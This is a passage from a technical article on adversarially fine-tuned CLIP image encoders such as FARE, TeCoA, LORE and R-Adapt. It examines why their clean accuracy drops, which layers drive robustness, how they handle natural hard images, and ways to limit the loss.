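| Without PCAM and EuroSAT | 75.8 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 32.8 | 33.1 |

The first row gives the published averages, and the other rows are calculated from the published scores. Excluding PCAM shrinks FARE-4's robustness lead from 0.5 points to about 0.1, and excluding EuroSAT as well puts TeCoA-4 slightly ahead. With 1,000 images per dataset, each robust average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so this test shows no clear difference in robustness between the two encoders. FARE-4's lead in clean accuracy is much larger than that error and remains after both exclusions.

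### Why accuracy falls

Researchers often attribute the loss to the narrow range of images used in fine-tuning, and the table partly supports this explanation. Classifying pet breeds, flowers and cars all depends on small visual differences, but FARE-4 loses only 6.1 points on pets, compared with 21.1 on flowers and 14.1 on cars. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds but very few kinds of flower. FARE doesn't use the labels, but it trains the encoder to preserve the embeddings of far more dog images than flower images.

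Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset seems to increase the loss of clean accuracy. When Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 1/255, FARE lost 3.6 points of average clean accuracy and TeCoA lost 11.0. In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, which used TinyImageNet at the same budget, FARE lost 10.5 points and TeCoA lost 21.3. The two tests use different datasets, and their training recipes may also differ, which can have a large effect. PMG-AFT, for example, lost 4.3 points in Wang and colleagues' test and 19.3 in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, although both fine-tuned it on TinyImageNet at 1/255.

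Another proposed cause of the drop in accuracy is the loss of fine detail. Xing and colleagues report in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP less sensitive to pixel changes by orders of magnitude. They believe this lower sensitivity makes the encoder robust, but argue that it also makes it "less expressive". FARE kept more of the original sensitivity than TeCoA and PMG-AFT and lost less clean accuracy, which fits this explanation. The differences across datasets fit it too, since FARE-4 loses 31% of CLIP's score on aircraft models and only 5% on sketches, which contain little texture.

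The encoder has apparently also become worse at handling blurry images, which are rare in ImageNet. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 77.7%. Lost detail can't explain this fall, because CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and have almost no fine detail after enlargement to 224 pixels.

A third explanation, central to *Navigating the Trade-off*, is that image embeddings drift away from the text embeddings. TeCoA moves clean embeddings much further from CLIP's than FARE does and loses more accuracy, so drift matters. But it doesn't always move images away from descriptions of their own class. Khodabandeh and colleagues compared clean images with 150 differently worded sentences about the correct class. The average cosine similarity was higher for FARE-2 and LORE-2 than for the original CLIP, although both encoders had lost clean accuracy. Accuracy can still fall if similarity to wrong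 classes rises even more, because the classifier picks the class with the highest similarity.

A network's limited capacity might also explain why robust training lowers clean accuracy. FARE-4 lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy by 15.5 points (from 64.1% to 48.6%), compared with 12.0 for the larger ViT-L/14. These networks also differ in patch size, but Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of DINOv2 with the same patch size and measured clean accuracy on ImageNet. Raising FARE's training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy by 14.1 points for the small network and 8.9 for the larger one.

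The small network did much better with LORE, though, so capacity isn't the whole reason. When trained at 8/255, it reached 75.1% clean accuracy with LORE and 55.1% with FARE. Its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was also higher with LORE, at 13.7% compared with 8.1%.

### Which layers change

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, tried to find where in the encoder robust accuracy rises and clean accuracy falls. They replaced parts of the original CLIP with FARE's, starting at the input, and measured clean and robust accuracy as they went.

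On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, replacing only the layer that turns patches into vectors raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention module in the first block raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining replacements added little. On ImageNet, the early replacements raised robustness but lowered clean accuracy. On the flower, food and car datasets, replacing the middle and deep layers lowered both robustness and clean accuracy.

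Nie and colleagues interpret the decline in the deeper layers as overfitting to ImageNet. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which introduced TGA-ZSR, associates overfitting with high robustness and low clean accuracy. The replacement experiment suggests that overfitting can also reduce robustness when the test images differ from the training images.

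FARE's first layer responds more strongly than CLIP's to low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, and less to high frequencies, which carry fine detail. The output of the attention module after it barely depends on the image. Its outputs for a plain white square and for 500 photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP. CLIP's first block most resembles the third to sixth blocks of the robust encoders, so the robust encoders seem to detect edges and textures later.

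The evidence that robustness comes from the first layers is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because the attack appears to have been poorly matched to the encoders. In the same paper, FARE's accuracy over 16 datasets falls only from 56.2% on clean images to 52.8% at 4/255, while Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE-4 fell from 61.1% to 32.4%. The most likely explanation, as in this group's earlier CSR tests, is that Nie and colleagues computed the adversarial images on the original CLIP. Such images depend on CLIP's first layer, so they could fail when another layer replaces it, even if FARE's robustness comes from elsewhere. Attacking each hybrid with its own gradients would show whether the first layers provide the robustness.

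This doubt doesn't apply to clean accuracy. Replacing the encoder's deeper layers with FARE's made it worse at recognising unmodified images of flowers, food and cars, which is good evidence that much of the avoidable accuracy loss arises in the deeper layers.

### Changing only the start of the network

Nie and colleagues' remedy, R-Adapt, leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen and imitates the two changes they found in the early layers.

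1. Blur the incoming image slightly. The filter multiplies each frequency by $e^{-D^2/(2\cdot 40^2)}$, where D is its distance from the lowest frequency. At D = 40 this keeps 61% of the signal, and at D = 80 it keeps 14%.
2. Mix the output h of the first attention module with a fixed matrix A, called the anchor, to get $\alpha A+\beta h$.

The simplest version takes A from CLIP's response to a white image and needs no training. Another takes A from a robust encoder such as FARE, with α = 1.2 and β = 0, so the first attention module outputs the same thing for every image. Image information then reaches later layers only through the connection that bypasses the module. R-Adapt+ instead trains A on adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet images, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

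The table gives average accuracy in percent over the 16 datasets. The attack is APGD with cross-entropy loss.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2 | 48.4 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5 | 55.6 |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0 | 57.2 |

R-Adapt+ loses only 2.8 points of clean accuracy, compared with 13.6 for FARE. In caption retrieval on clean Flickr30k images, R-Adapt+ ranked the correct caption first for 83.6% of images, compared with 78.3% for FARE and 86.0% for CLIP. The loss still varies by dataset. In an ablation, the blur and the anchor together lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points on Caltech256 but by 10.2 on Food101, where classification presumably depends more on texture.

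The robust column has the same problem as the replacement experiment. Before anyone chooses R-Adapt over FARE, it needs a test against an attacker who computes gradients through the blur and the anchor. Its results in VLMs need the same test. On Qwen3-VL, R-Adapt+ raised the share of captions that named the right object from 28.7% to 76.7% under an attack at 16/255. The score on clean images stayed at 100%, but naming one object is easy and wouldn't reveal a loss of detail.

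### Natural images that fool an encoder

Training against computed perturbations doesn't necessarily help with photographs that are confusing for other reasons. Jia and colleagues tested this on 22 models in an audit, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*. Their models included three of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, four FARE encoders and two TeCoA encoders. They used three kinds of difficult image:

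- objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat with a label reading "dog", including 1,000 real photographs from a dataset called RTA-100;
- ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 unmodified photographs that people usually recognise but that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong;
- generated pictures of animals in odd scenes, made from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

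Jia and colleagues conclude that the robust CLIP encoders did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases across classification, segmentation (outlining objects) and visual question answering. The robust encoders averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100. Heat maps showed that their attention was less concentrated than CLIP's but still drawn to misleading text in the images.

The audit supports a warning against treating "robust" as a general property, but not the stronger claim that adversarial fine-tuning amplifies natural weaknesses. Jia and colleagues point out that the encoders have comparable accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. However, all six robust encoders were fine-tuned on ImageNet, so that comparison does not show the clean accuracy they lost on other datasets. That loss may explain much of the result. The audit also compares averages over families of encoders, and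 the families can differ in size as well as in training.

Other natural changes do less harm. FARE-2 matches CLIP on sketches and loses only 2.4 points on ImageNet-R. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that ordinary image corruptions substantially reduced FARE-2's accuracy but reduced LORE-2's much less. LORE-2 even beat the original CLIP on JPEG-compressed images.

SigLIP 2 did best overall in the audit, without any adversarial fine-tuning. It is a better choice than a robust version of the 2021 CLIP for a system that must handle stickers and unusual scenes but not computed perturbations.

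### Ways to limit the loss

The training budget is the simplest way to control how much clean accuracy is lost. On ViT-L/14, with PCAM excluded, moving from FARE-2 to FARE-4 lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 points. It raises robust accuracy by 10.2 points at 4/255 but only about 2.4 at 2/255, so the larger budget is a poor choice for someone who expects only very small perturbations. Training at 1/255 reduces clean accuracy even less, but FARE's ViT-B/32 encoder trained this way kept almost no accuracy at 4/255.

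Limiting how far clean embeddings may move, as LORE does, can improve both clean and robust accuracy, with the largest gains at high training budgets.

Weight interpolation needs no further training. Wortsman and colleagues introduced it for ordinary fine-tuning in 2022, in a method called WiSE-FT. As *Text Descriptions are Compressive and Invariant Representations for Visual Learning* (2023) explains, a fine-tuned model does better than the original on its training task and worse on unfamiliar data, and averaging the two sets of weights can help with both. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta_r$ for the robust ones, the mixture is

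$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\,\theta_r+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 .$$

Setting α to 0 gives the original encoder, and 1 gives the robust one. The robust encoder needs to be fine-tuned from the original, because averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces a network that doesn't work.

Robustness may disappear faster than clean accuracy returns. In the linear model from the first section, the most an attacker can change the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose that sum is 100 for the original model and 5 for the robust one. With α = 0.9, the sum for the mixture can be as high as 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5, so adding a tenth of the original weights can nearly triple the damage. A deep network needn't follow this calculation, so the developer has to measure the result:

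1. Make mixtures with α between 0.5 and 1, in steps of 0.1.
2. Measure each one's clean accuracy on datasets outside the training set.
3. Attack each mixture using its own gradients, because images made on either original encoder would test only transfer.
4. Choose the mixture with the best clean accuracy among those that are robust enough, then test it on fresh images.

There is little evidence on how well interpolation works for robust encoders. Wang and colleagues report that PMG-AFT had higher clean and robust accuracy than interpolation, but their comparison covers small perturbations on ViT-B/32. Nie and colleagues' replacement experiment amounts to using α = 1 in the early layers and α = 0 in the rest. Given their clean results, it may be worth trying a high α near the input and a lower one in the deeper layers, which would take little compute for anyone who already has a robust encoder.

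More varied data is the direct remedy for a narrow training set. ΔCLIP, the larger network trained adversarially on web images, avoided most of the loss in accuracy but still fell well behind on EuroSAT, where Schlarmann and colleagues measured 37.8% on clean images, against 62.6% for CLIP ViT-L/14. A developer whose images are unusual should therefore include some of them in training. FARE and LORE make this easy because they need no labels.
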